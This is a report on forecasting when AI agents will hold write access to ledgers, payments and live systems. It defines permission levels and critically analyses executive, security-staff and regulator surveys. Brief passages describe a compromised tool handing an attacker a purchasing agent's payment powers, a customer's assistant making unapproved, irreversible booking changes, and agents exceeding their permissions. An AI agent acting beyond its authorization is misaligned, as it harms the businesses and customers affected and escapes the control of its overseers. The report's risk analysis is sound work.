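# Forecasting when AI agents will hold write access to financial and operational systems

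## What write access is, and what a forecast of it must specify

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks. A chatbot can explain how to look for an unpaid bill, while an agent connected to the accounting software can find the bill and, if it has permission, pay it. The term has no settled definition, even among the leading AI companies. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) notes that OpenAI's definition emphasizes doing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's emphasizes the language model directing its own steps and tool use. A mostly fixed script with one language-model step might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so two careful surveys of "companies using agents" can count different things.

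Organizations keep their official facts in systems of record, such as the general ledger and the customer database. If the ledger shows $4,200 owing to a paper supplier, that is the debt for accounting purposes. Many companies run their accounts, purchasing, stock and often payroll through one suite of enterprise resource planning (ERP) software. Operational systems also include the code and settings that run a live website or app. Read access lets a person or program view what is in these systems, while write access lets them change it, for instance by adding a supplier record, posting an entry, releasing a payment or altering a customer's address.

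The date when agents get write access matters for safety because an agent that is mistaken, manipulated or misaligned (pursuing aims its operators did not intend) can do direct harm only through what it has permission to change. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in that agent's workflow gains all of the agent's access, and can rewrite contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert.

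### How a program gets permission

Software gets access to a company's systems much as a new employee does. It needs an account, so the system can tell who is acting, and credentials, such as a password or digital key, to prove that the account is its own. The account has a role, which is a set of permissions to see some things and change others. An approval rule may also hold certain changes until somebody else accepts them.

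The Payables Agent, which handles supplier invoices in Microsoft's Business Central ERP software, has all four. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* states that the agent works under its own user identity, so the audit trail records its actions separately from other users', and that an administrator assigns its permission sets. According to an earlier version of the FAQ, those sets can let the agent read one kind of data and update or delete another, and a company can add a workflow that holds a change until a second user approves it. Business Central agents generally have a further safeguard. When an employee schedules a task for an agent, Microsoft runs it with only the permissions the two share, so a clerk who may not create suppliers cannot have the agent create them.

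*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes building on the same kind of mechanisms, much of which already exist. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects agents to tools and data, already relies on OAuth, an older standard under which a program presents a token that carries specific rights.

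People in a hurry give agents access in less orderly ways. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a later post by two of the same researchers, describes users handing the agent their own password. Others give it a long-lived API key, a secret string that works for whoever holds it and often gives access to an entire service, or run the agent on their own computer under their own account, where it can do much of what they can. An agent may then hold write access that nobody decided to grant, and if it uses an employee's login, the records may show only the employee. So when a company says in a survey that its agents cannot change anything, it is describing its policy, which may differ from the access its agents actually have.

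### The five permission levels

Graded scales of automation are old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea work, and the levels of driving automation are a more familiar example. Five levels are enough for write access. To illustrate them, suppose the paper supplier's invoice for $4,200 arrives by email as a PDF.

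At *read only*, the agent can open the invoice, look up the supplier and warn a clerk that the same bill came in last month, but it changes nothing. At *draft*, it fills in the entry (supplier, amount, which account to charge) and leaves it in a holding area. A person then posts the entry to the ledger and later makes the payment. At *execute with approval*, the agent itself prepares and submits the posting or the payment, and a person approves each one before it takes effect.

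At *execute within limits*, the agent acts without a person approving each item. It pays the $4,200 invoice because the company has set a limit of, say, $5,000 per invoice for suppliers on an approved list. An invoice for $5,001 goes to a human. At *unrestricted*, the agent can pay any amount to anyone.

Write access to the system of record starts at "execute with approval". Saving a draft is also a write in the database sense, but it does not change the official records or send out any money.

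The same ladder applies to operational systems, where the change might be to a customer's delivery address or to a setting that turns a feature of a live app on or off.

| Permission level | Customer record | Live software setting |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Looks up the address | Reads the setting and the error logs |
| Draft | Prepares the new address for a clerk to enter | Writes out the proposed change for an engineer to make |
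| Execute with approval | Submits the change, which takes effect once a clerk accepts it | Submits the change, which goes live once an engineer accepts it |
| Execute within limits | Changes addresses alone, but cannot touch bank details | Changes the setting alone for up to 5 percent of users |
| Unrestricted | Edits, merges or deletes any record | Changes any setting for everyone |

Limits on financial actions are naturally set in money. Operational actions mostly lack a natural unit, so their limits are set by type of record or by how many users a change can affect. In both cases, "within limits" covers a very wide range. A company that lets an agent pay bills of up to $50 is at the same level as one that allows $5 million. A cap on each payment also doesn't prevent fifty payments of $4,900 in an afternoon unless there is a cap on the daily total.

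A single product can operate at more than one level. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent that picks up an email for a human supervisor to review. The agent then extracts the data, identifies the supplier and suggests how to book each line. The supervisor can correct this draft before the agent turns it into a purchase invoice. According to the FAQ, a human must approve that final conversion and the creation of any new supplier, and nothing can be posted without human approval. The agent is therefore at the "execute with approval" level for supplier records but still at the "draft" level for the ledger. Microsoft also intends to make some steps optional over time, depending on configuration. If those include the reviews, a customer could move up a level by changing a setting, without waiting for a better model.

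That possibility is the reason to keep permission separate from ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that autonomy is a design decision developers can make independently of an agent's capability. They can require a very able agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple work. The paper also has five levels, named for the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer). The name "approver" can be misleading. As *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* summarizes it, the approver approves actions only in risk scenarios specified beforehand, so this level is closer to execute within limits than to execute with approval.

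Approval settings can also overstate how much people review. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", it still created an email draft without asking, apparently because a language model had reviewed and allowed the action. Users could not turn this off without revoking the tool. An email draft is nearly harmless, but anyone counting companies by their settings would have put that agent a level too low. The Australian Signals Directorate explicitly says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Even asking a person may provide little protection, since NIST warns that people who see too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex.

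### Segregation of duties, and what an agent cannot take back

Companies do not trust individual humans with unchecked write access either. Under a rule called segregation of duties, no single person or program may both create and approve the same transaction. Without it, one employee could invent a supplier, bill the company in the supplier's name and pay the bill. Companies require many of these approvals to comply with law and audit standards.

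The Payables Agent cannot commit this fraud by itself. When it creates a supplier, the software blocks the new record for all processing until a person unblocks it. Microsoft notes that staff usually phone the supplier's finance department first, a check that many audits require. It is less clear whether a second agent could replace the second person. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests approval by several agents for moderate stakes, and by a human as well for high stakes. But two agents running on the same model may well accept the same forged invoice, in which case the second approval adds much less protection than it appears to. A literally unrestricted agent in finance would break the rule, because it could both create a supplier and pay it.

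How much write access matters depends on whether an action can be undone, which *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), calls reversibility. The paper's examples of irreversible actions include executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry can be undone, so it needs lighter control. In accounting, a wrong ledger entry can be cancelled with a correcting one, but money sent to a fraudster's account often can't be recovered.

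The cases in between are harder to classify because reversing a command doesn't always reverse its effects. An engineer can restore a software setting in seconds but can't recover the orders that customers failed to place in the meantime. Changing a supplier's bank details is worse. The edit is easy to reverse until the next payment run, when the company sends money to the new account. A rule that limits an agent's payments but lets it edit records freely would not prevent this.

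### Inside and outside agents

The agents discussed so far belong to the organization whose systems they change. A customer's agent can also act on a bank or a shop from outside, using the customer's login. Booth and colleagues confine their first project to agents inside an enterprise, which has more control over them and can see more of what they do. NIST says a business may struggle even to tell a customer's agent from a human, particularly if the customer has shared a password.

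The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case from August in which a customer's AI assistant made unapproved changes in a gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which its user had not explicitly approved and which it could not reverse. Only places in gym classes were at stake, but the assistant had changed operational records. This can happen to a business that has never given an agent an account, and a manager surveyed about whether AI agents could change the booking system would probably say no.

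Inside and outside agents need separate forecasts. An inside agent gains authority when its employer grants it, but an outside agent can gain it as soon as a customer shares a login. The bank or shop may find out later or not at all.

### Five things to fix before asking when

When agents will hold write access depends on the organization, the system, and the permissions involved. Agents already have write access to some systems at some companies, but a large bank may never give an unrestricted agent write access to its payment system. A forecast must therefore specify five things: the permission level, the type of system, the population of organizations, the measure, and the source used to determine the outcome.

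A forecast of "execute within limits" should state the limit. The type of system matters because a company may let an agent change live software while refusing it write access to the ledger for years. Figures mislead most easily through the choice of population. In a hypothetical case where 30 percent of companies use agents and half of those let an agent post entries, "half of companies using agents" and "15 percent of companies" are both correct, and a headline could use either.

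The choice of measure can change the answer further. Imagine a company that pays 10,000 invoices a month, worth $50 million in total. Its agent pays the 6,000 smallest without approval, at an average of $200 each. The agent therefore handles 60 percent of the transactions but only $1.2 million, or 2.4 percent, of the money. A survey that counts firms would simply count this company as one that has given an agent write access. Someone worried about a catastrophic loss should want the share of money, and someone interested in clerical jobs the share of transactions. Counting firms is easier than measuring either share, because it takes only one question per firm.

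A forecast must also specify what evidence will be used to resolve it. A vendor's documentation can show that a feature exists, but not that anyone has turned it on. A survey records what respondents believe about their own systems, with the blind spots already described. Transaction logs would be the best source if agents have their own accounts, but companies have little reason to publish them.

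Take the vague question "When will companies let AI agents move money?" A checkable version might read:

> By December 31, 2028, will at least 20 percent of US companies with more than 1,000 employees have an AI agent of their own that releases supplier payments from the company's ERP, up to a limit of at least $1,000 per payment, without a person approving each one? The first random-sample survey of finance chiefs published in 2029 that covers payments made in December 2028 will settle the question. If none appears by the end of 2029, the question is void.

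The date, the 20 percent and the $1,000 are placeholders that a forecaster can change. The other wording keeps the forecast from coming true too easily. "Of their own" excludes customers' agents, "no person approving each one" excludes agents that only queue payments for a clerk, and "payments actually made" excludes pilots and plans. The void clause is also needed, because a survey that measures only whether a company "uses autonomous agents in finance" could report 80 percent without resolving this question.

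## Surveys of executives: what they say they would let agents do

Most executive surveys from 2025 and 2026 measured what respondents would allow or feel comfortable with, and few measured what agents at their companies actually do. The answers range from 0 to 88 percent. Much of that spread comes from who answered and how pollsters worded the questions, so those details matter more than a survey's headline figure.

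### Sixty executives at a time

PYMNTS, a news and research company that covers payments, surveys executives about AI every few months, usually 60 at a time. In the rounds from July 2025 to June 2026, all the executives worked at US firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. PYMNTS presents most of the resulting reports as its own exclusives and names no outside sponsor.

PYMNTS's *How Agentic AI Went From Zero to CFO Test Runs* (2025) reports a survey of 60 chief financial officers conducted between July 15 and 25, 2025. The survey defined "access" as both a direct view of internal directories, such as lists of employees, customers and vendors, and permission to act on them, for instance by sending messages or initiating payments. None of the 60 would grant agents substantial or full access. Five (8.3 percent) would grant moderate access, 27 (45 percent) limited access and 28 (47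 percent) none. PYMNTS's *AI Agents in the Enterprise* (2025), a data book on the same survey, describes moderate access as using the directories and executing tasks with human approval, which is the "execute with approval" level. Limited access presumably meant less, such as looking things up.

The same data book reports that 43 percent of companies already using or piloting agents would grant moderate access, but that is three of only seven such companies among the 60 surveyed. Even so, the link between use and willingness is probably real. Five executives in the whole survey were willing to grant moderate access, and if use and willingness were unrelated, at least three of the five would come from those seven companies only about once in a hundred surveys. Using agents may lead finance chiefs to trust them, or finance chiefs who already trusted agents may have been more likely to try them.

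PYMNTS surveyed 60 chief product officers from August 7 to 22, and 98 percent would not give agents "action-level access to core systems", according to *Agentic AI Finds a Foothold in the Automated Enterprise* (2025). When PYMNTS surveyed 60 product chiefs again from November 20 to 28, refusal had fallen to 63.3 percent, according to *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026). The second report's "nearly 40%" open to some autonomy is therefore 36.7 percent, or 22 people. At technology companies, 30.8 percent were ready to provide full access, meaning broad authority to act across functions.

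*Wholesale Writes the AI Playbook* (PYMNTS, 2026) surveyed 60 senior technology executives in May 2026 about how much authority they would give an agent today. Their companies make, move or sell goods, and the report splits them into three groups of 20. All 20 wholesale firms would allow look-up access only, as would 18 of the 20 retailers and 17 of the 20 construction and manufacturing firms. Of the remaining five firms, four would allow no access and one, a retailer, would allow some execution with human approval, so the "5 percent" reported for retail is one respondent. No firm would allow fully autonomous action.

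The newest figures come from an index of large US companies that PYMNTS published in November 2026. PYMNTS's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports that 89 percent of enterprises use agents in at least one business area, but 2 percent would let agents perform routine tasks independently. Another 18 percent would let them act with human approval, and 78 percent would give them read-only access.

| Survey date | Respondents | Subject of the question | Result |
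|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 60 finance chiefs, revenue of $250 million or more | Plans to use agents | 85% have none |
| July 2025 | 60 finance chiefs | Viewing internal directories and acting on them | 0% full or substantial, 8% moderate, 45% limited, 47% none |
| August 2025 | 60 product chiefs | Action-level access to core systems | 98% refuse |
| November 2025 | 60 product chiefs | "Meaningful autonomy", including access to directories | 63% refuse |
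| March 2026 | 60 technology executives in finance, healthcare and media | The role of AI in five years | Under 20% expect semi-autonomous AI |
| May 2026 | 60 technology executives at goods firms | Authority they would give an agent today | 92% look-up only, 7% none, 2% with approval |
| November 2026 (published) | Large US companies | Authority they would give an agent | 78% read only, 18% with approval, 2% independent |

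### Why the rounds are not a trend line

Surveys put the share of executives willing to let agents act at 8 percent in July 2025, 2 percent in August, 37 percent in November, 2 percent in May 2026 and 20 percent in November 2026. These swings mostly reflect differences between the surveys, since large companies are unlikely to have changed their minds four times in 16 months.

Executives' answers vary with their job titles because they picture different agents. The product chiefs were most interested in agents for customer research and for managing products from launch to retirement, where a mistake might mean a bad report. A finance chief asked about agents that "initiate payments" thinks of money leaving the company. Answers also vary by industry. Technology companies pushed up the November 2025 figure but were absent from the May 2026 survey of goods firms.

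The wording may matter most. In July 2025, 45 percent of finance chiefs said they would allow limited access and 8 percent said they would allow moderate access, so 53 percent were open to some access. That is more than the 37 percent of product chiefs in November, yet PYMNTS presented the July result as caution and the November one as a breakthrough. An executive who would only let an agent look up a supplier might count as open in one report and as restrictive in another.

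The two rounds of product chiefs are the most likely to show a real trend, because the job title and company size stayed the same. Neither chance nor the mix of industries plausibly explains a rise from one willing respondent to 22. The published percentages imply that the August sample had about 27 goods firms, 23 services firms and 10 technology firms, and the November sample 31, 16 and 13. Applying November's answers to August's mix gives 38 percent, slightly more than the actual result. But PYMNTS describes the August question as one about core systems and the November results partly as access to directories. A product chief could refuse an agent access to the ledger and allow it access to the staff list without any change of mind. Some of the increase may be real, but the reports do not show how much. PYMNTS has not always treated it as real. In July 2026, its *Companies Trust AI's Advice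 but Not Its Actions* still gave August's 98 percent figure without mentioning November's.

PYMNTS has drawn a trend across unlike samples. It reported "a steep drop in skepticism" because the share of finance chiefs with no plans to adopt agents fell from 85 percent in May 2025 to 65 percent in July. But according to *The Agentic Trust Gap* (2025), which PYMNTS produced with AI-ID, the May survey included companies with revenue as low as $250 million, while the July survey started at $1 billion. The report also opens by stating that 11 percent of finance chiefs were testing agents. Later figures in the report show that this was 11 percent of the nine who were considering agents, or one company.

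Five-year expectations show the same problem. PYMNTS's *Financial Services Pulls Ahead in the Enterprise AI Race* (2026) found in March that fewer than 20 percent of executives in finance, healthcare and media expected semi-autonomous systems to become the norm within five years. Two months later, 40 of the 60 goods firms (67 percent) named semi-autonomous AI with human oversight as their main five-year goal. The two figures come from different industries, and a goal is easier to endorse than a prediction, so the higher figure does not mean that expectations tripled in two months.

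### How far 60 answers can be trusted

Even a perfectly worded question leaves the luck of the draw. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In a survey of 60 executives, a result of 40 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it is compatible with a true share anywhere from 28 to 52 percent.

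This formula fails when nobody gives the answer, because it then yields a margin of zero, as though 60 refusals proved that every finance chief in the country would refuse. A better method is to work out how common willingness could be while still leaving a fair chance of missing it. Suppose a share p of all finance chiefs would grant full access. A randomly chosen one would refuse with probability 1 − p, and all n would refuse with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit for p, at 95 percent confidence, is the value at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

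(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives 5 percent for zero out of 60, against an exact 4.9 percent, and 15 percent for zero out of 20, against an exact 13.9 percent.

No CFO surveyed would grant full access, which means that probably fewer than one in 20 CFOs would. The wholesale firms surveyed were unanimous, but up to one in eight firms in their industry might let an agent do more than look things up. The limit is tightest for the long-run question. None of the 120 respondents in March and May 2026 expected or wanted fully autonomous AI within five years, so the upper limit is 2.5 percent for that mix of industries.

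The estimates for subgroups are much less precise. The retail figure rests on one respondent out of 20, so its exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 25 percent. The 30.8 percent of technology companies ready to give agents full access represents four of 13 companies, with an interval of 9 to 61 percent. Wholesale firms look keener than retailers on semi-autonomous AI, 85 percent to 60 percent, but each group has only 20 firms, so the margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 27 points.

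PYMNTS calls its goods-firm figures "directional given sample sizes", which is fair. Sampling-error calculations account only for chance and assume a random sample. Executives who agree to answer questions about AI may be more enthusiastic about it than those who don't respond, and a larger sample recruited the same way would not correct that bias.

### Bigger samples

In May and June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner surveyed 360 IT application leaders, who are responsible for their company's business software. They worked at organizations in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific with at least 250 full-time employees. Gartner (2025) found that 75 percent were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of AI agent. Only 15 percent were "considering, piloting, or deploying" fully autonomous agents, which Gartner defined as goal-driven tools that do not require human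 oversight. The margin of sampling error on that figure is less than 4 points either way. The larger uncertainty comes from the word "considering", which groups companies that have only discussed such agents with companies that have deployed them. The share with such agents in use must be below 15 percent, possibly far below.

This sample is also closer to operational systems than those of the finance surveys. Fifty-five percent of respondents put customer service among the three areas agents would affect most, second only to analytics. A customer service agent can be useful if it can change an address or an order but not the ledger, so a finance chief's refusal is weak evidence about what such an agent would be allowed to do.

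In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services asked 603 business and technology leaders worldwide how far they trusted agents, in a survey sponsored by Amazon Web Services and Workato, which sells automation software. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in Fortune that 6 percent fully trusted agents to run core business processes autonomously. Another 43 percent trusted them only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39 percent restricted them to supervised uses or noncore processes. The share of companies willing to let agents act alone on something could be put at 6 percent or 49 percent, because a "routine operational task" might be anything from sorting emails to issuing refunds. Nine percent had fully deployed agents, so some companies evidently did so without fully trusting them with core processes.

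Deloitte's *Finance Trends* has the largest sample. It surveyed 1,434 finance leaders in 26 countries in spring 2026, all at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Chief financial officers made up 38 percent, and the rest were one level below. Of all respondents, 77 percent were comfortable with agents moving beyond recommendations "into some form of autonomous decision-making", but only 14 percent were comfortable with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions. The margins of error are about 2 points, so sampling error is no longer a serious concern.

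Neither figure fits neatly onto the five permission levels, because the survey questions were about decisions and the levels are about actions. An agent with only read access might decide by itself that an invoice is a duplicate. Another might have write access but make no autonomous decisions, because it submits every payment in the company for a clerk to approve. The 77 percent is therefore not a measure of how many executives would let an agent post entries, although reports of the survey make it easy to read it that way. Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* (2026) also reports that 55 percent require some human oversight before they are comfortable deploying agents in finance.

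In an earlier Deloitte poll, *Trust main barrier to agentic AI adoption in finance and accounting*, 19.9 percent did not trust agents to make decisions in any capacity. About 80 percent did not say this, which is close to the 77 percent of 2026. Only 2.7 percent trusted agents to "always" make decisions, including judgment calls. The word "always" makes this figure hard to compare with the later 14 percent, so the two don't show a fivefold rise in trust. Few people would trust even a human colleague always to make the right judgment call.

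The most permissive answers come from a survey for OvationCXM, which sells software that coordinates customer service at banks. In April 2026, the panel provider Centiment surveyed 522 finance professionals at US companies with revenue from below $5 million to above $1 billion. OvationCXM (2026) reports that 72 percent would allow agents to act in their banking workflows if it were "secure and compliant". OvationCXM's *When AI Agents Become Banking Customers* reports that 88 percent of the same respondents would allow "autonomous workflows" to run banking tasks with appropriate controls in place. It also reports that more than three quarters of those already using AI tools are comfortable with agents, nearly 20 points above the whole sample, so somewhere near 60 percent of the whole sample must be comfortable with agents without an explicit condition.

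It would be odd to say no to a secure and compliant agent, and a yes does not show whether the respondent thinks today's agents qualify. OvationCXM's definition of agentic AI also includes "established rules, limits, approvals and governance controls", so a respondent could have either execute with approval or execute within limits in mind. The press release refers to "finance leaders", but OvationCXM lists 67 percent of them as finance or accounting managers or directors and only 5 percent, about 26 people, as chief financial officers. The company also sells the kind of connections for agents that it advises banks to build now.

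The OvationCXM survey does cover dates, which makes it useful for forecasting. Among respondents not yet using agentic AI, 47 percent plan to adopt it within 24 months (by April 2028). The tasks respondents most often plan to give agents in that time include accounts payable, the financial close, and payments and transfers. The 47 percent excludes companies that already use agents, so converting it to a share of all companies requires knowing what share already use them. If 20 percent did, for example, and every company that planned to adopt agents did so, the total would be 20 + 0.47 × 80, or about 58 percent.

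### From saying yes to giving permission

Finance teams have so far used agents much less than executives' plans and interest would suggest. In July 2025, 63 percent of the finance chiefs in the PYMNTS survey were very or extremely interested in using agents to manage costs and working capital. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reported that 5 percent of finance teams were using agents for cash flow, compared with 6 percent a year earlier. Over the same year, the share using generative AI for cash flow, which produces text and analysis without acting, rose from 16 to 80 percent, so slow purchasing departments cannot fully explain the low use of agents.

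In the first quarter of 2026, Forrester, another research firm, surveyed 1,279 people with responsibility for or influence over their organizations' financial operations. The survey, conducted for the payments company Airwallex, asked about present practice. On average, AI supported 63 percent of core finance workflows for simple or pre-configured tasks, while 11 percent of workflows ran autonomously with minimal human input. The 11 percent is an average share of workflows, so it doesn't show how many companies let AI run any of them autonomously. A few companies could account for most of it, or nearly all could have one small autonomous process. The figure is still a better guide to practice in 2026 than the 72 percent who would permit agents under ideal conditions.

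Willingness is more informative about the order in which permissions will come. Executives in every survey here accept supervised or routine action more readily than unsupervised action on important matters. PYMNTS's *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025) found a similar pattern when it asked 60 finance chiefs about individual tasks in October 2025. Of these, 52 percent would let autonomous AI suggest changes to liquidity or the timing of payments, a task that needs no write access. Fewer than a third would let it run the month-end close or reconcile accounts between subsidiaries.

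None of these published results gives a dollar amount. A finance chief who rejects "full access" may still accept an agent that pays utility bills under $500, and probably wouldn't count that as a yes to the question. The strict surveys therefore tend to underestimate how many executives would let agents "execute within limits". Support for oversight is also hard to interpret. *Agentic AI is handling more finance work but can CFOs trust it*, in Journal of Accountancy, reports on a survey of 100 finance chiefs for the technology company Maximor, in which two-thirds called human oversight of agents in finance extremely or very critical to accuracy. Oversight could mean reviewing paid invoices every week or approving each one before payment, and only prior approval keeps an agent from paying on its own.

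Surveys of willingness also miss authority that agents gain without a decision by the executive answering. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports that nine in ten financial services firms surveyed in June 2026 had scaled up new AI tools in payments and finance, with treasury management and accounts payable among the leading uses. What those tools are allowed to change depends on administrator-controlled settings, like those in Microsoft's Payables Agent, that a finance chief may never see. In Deloitte's survey of 200 North American finance chiefs in the second quarter of 2026, only 19 percent said they had the most responsibility for AI governance at their company, while a third named the chief information security officer. In other surveys, security staff seem to say the opposite of what executives say about how much agents can do.

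## Surveys of security staff and regulated firms: what agents can already reach

Pollsters usually ask security staff what AI can already reach, but tend to ask executives what they would permit. The security staff's answers sound alarming next to the executives' caution. In Saviynt's *2026 CISO AI Risk Report* (2026), 71 percent of respondents say AI tools have access to core systems such as Salesforce, used by many companies for customer records, and SAP, a widely used ERP suite. Only 16 percent say their organization governs that access effectively.

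### What security staff report

For the Saviynt report, the research firm Cybersecurity Insiders surveyed 235 people at US and UK organizations with at least 5,000 employees. Saviynt calls them CISOs (chief information security officers) in its headline figures, though they also include chief information officers and other senior security staff. It also uses "AI" loosely, to cover copilots and any app built on a language model as well as agents. An assistant that summarizes a customer's history inside Salesforce therefore counts toward the 71 percent even if it can't edit any fields. Saviynt says that many AI tools have write access when read-only access would do, but doesn't say how many.

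Baron (2026) reports a survey specifically about agents, in which the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, questioned 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Of these, 67 percent said their organizations use agents to automate tasks, but the tasks could range from sorting support tickets to paying suppliers, so we can infer little about permissions from this figure. Agents interact with internal applications or their programming interfaces at 56 percent of organizations, with cloud-hosted business software at 49 percent, and with the pipelines that test and release new software at 35 percent. "Interact" covers both reading and writing. An agent in a release pipeline is probably there to change something, but it could just be reading test logs.

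In Baron's survey figures, 32 percent of respondents can "very clearly" distinguish what agents do from what humans do. Baron reports the other 68 percent as unable to distinguish them clearly, but that group includes people who can tell fairly well. In the same survey, 69 percent at least somewhat agreed that they can trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it. Given time, most of these organizations could probably work out who changed a supplier's bank details, but they might not notice that day that an agent had done it.

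One of Baron's questions comes close to separating the permission levels. Asked what controls apply to agents' high-impact or sensitive actions, 53 percent named human approval or review. Even if the other 47 percent include all of the 18 percent of organizations without agents, 29 percent use agents and did not report human approval for sensitive actions. But some sensitive actions, such as opening payroll files, require only read access.

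The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a survey of 445 IT and security professionals, which the Alliance ran in September and November 2025 for Zenity, a company that sells security software for agents. In the survey, 53 percent said agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 47 percent had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Only 8 percent said their agents never exceed their permissions. From this, Zenity's chief executive claimed that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", which counts everyone who did not answer "never". Neither the 53 percent nor the 47 percent measures write access, because an agent can exceed its permissions or cause a security incident just by opening a confidential folder.

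Reported incident rates also depend heavily on the question asked. Saviynt found that 33 percent of organizations had an incident or a contained near miss in a year. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found that 58 percent of executives reported an AI-related security issue or close call, also within a year. In a survey of people in financial services, 20 percent reported AI-related incidents, another 21 percent were unsure, and nearly a third skipped the question.

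### Financial firms and their regulators

The third survey, Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), does measure how much agents are allowed to do. It collected 340 responses between January 15 and March 1, 2026. Sixty-two percent of respondents said their organizations use agents, which the survey defined broadly enough to include simple task bots, and 11 percent did not know. The headline finding is that 93 percent of organizations using agents give them some autonomy, but most of these give only "limited autonomy", which Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments?* (2026) describes as performing tasks with active human oversight. Only 38 percent of organizations using agents, or 24 percent of all respondents, let an agent act alone on anything.

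The Cloud Security Alliance recruited respondents for *State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services* through its membership, partner organizations and industry events. The questionnaire's opening page offers a prize draw for gift cards and exam tokens. Several respondents could work at the same bank, and some work for cloud providers or regulators, so the percentages describe interested professionals more than a population of firms.

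The Bank of England ran the latest round of UK regulators' survey of firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the questions about agents. Of those 105, 80 percent have deployed agents and another 14 percent plan to within a year.

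The two surveys use similar words for different things, so the table matches their categories to the permission levels as closely as the definitions allow. The Alliance's shares are recalculated as percentages of all respondents, including those without agents.

| Survey | Category | Share | Closest permission level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | No autonomy: humans make all decisions | 4% | Read only or draft |
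| Cloud Security Alliance | Limited: active human oversight | 34% | Draft or execute with approval |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Conditional: acts alone when risk is low | 20% | Execute within limits |
| Cloud Security Alliance | High: acts alone on critical matters | 3% | Execute within very wide limits |
| DIGIT | Decision support | 80% | Read only or draft |
| DIGIT | Executes actions within predefined rules | 46% | Execute within limits |
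| DIGIT | Conditional: certain actions need approval | 22% | Execute within limits |
| DIGIT | Broad autonomy | 2% | Execute within very wide limits |

The 46 percent is the highest figure for unsupervised action in any survey so far, and it comes from regulators, who have no product to sell. It represents 48 firms if it is a share of all 105, or 39 firms (37 percent of the full sample) if it is a share of the 84 with agents. The 2 percent is two firms either way, and with a sample this small the true share could be from about 0.2 to 7 percent.

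Those rule-bound actions mostly don't involve money. The firms use agents mainly for office productivity and coding. At most 9 percent use agents, or plan to within a year, for any one sensitive activity, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Automated messages to customers are more common. 16 percent of firms use agents for them now, and 34 percent either do or plan to. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times article on the survey, adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself.

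In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), based on 118 firms, 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2 percent were fully autonomous. The match with the 2026 figure of 2 percent is a coincidence and doesn't show that autonomy stood still, because the 2024 figures are shares of AI uses and the 2026 figure is a share of firms. If one of a bank's fifty AI systems were autonomous, 2 percent of its uses would count as autonomous by the first measure, and the whole bank would count by the second. The 2024 questions also covered AI of every kind, including conventional fraud models that block card payments, which make automated decisions but aren't agents.

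Outside the UK, Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52 percent were adopting agentic AI, with 29 percent of all firms piloting it and 23 percent at a more mature stage. Adoption was higher among financial technology companies (57 percent) than traditional institutions (45 percent). The sample leans toward small firms: 37 percent have 50 employees or fewer, and 53 percent spend less than $100,000 a year on AI. The report's stages are based on how widely a firm uses the technology, so a firm whose agents only summarize documents could be "scaling" while a firm piloting one payment agent counts as less advanced. For a forecast of write access, the figures mainly show that about half of such firms had agents they could give it to by January 2026.

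### Why the two groups of surveys seem to clash

Executives and security staff do not disagree about access alone. In PYMNTS's November 2026 index, 98 percent of large US companies would give agents at least read-only access, and in the Saviynt report, 71 percent of respondents say AI tools have access to core systems. An executive who says "look-up only" and a security chief who says "it can get into SAP" may be describing the same agent. The difference between read and write access explains most of the apparent disagreement and is the best-supported explanation for it.

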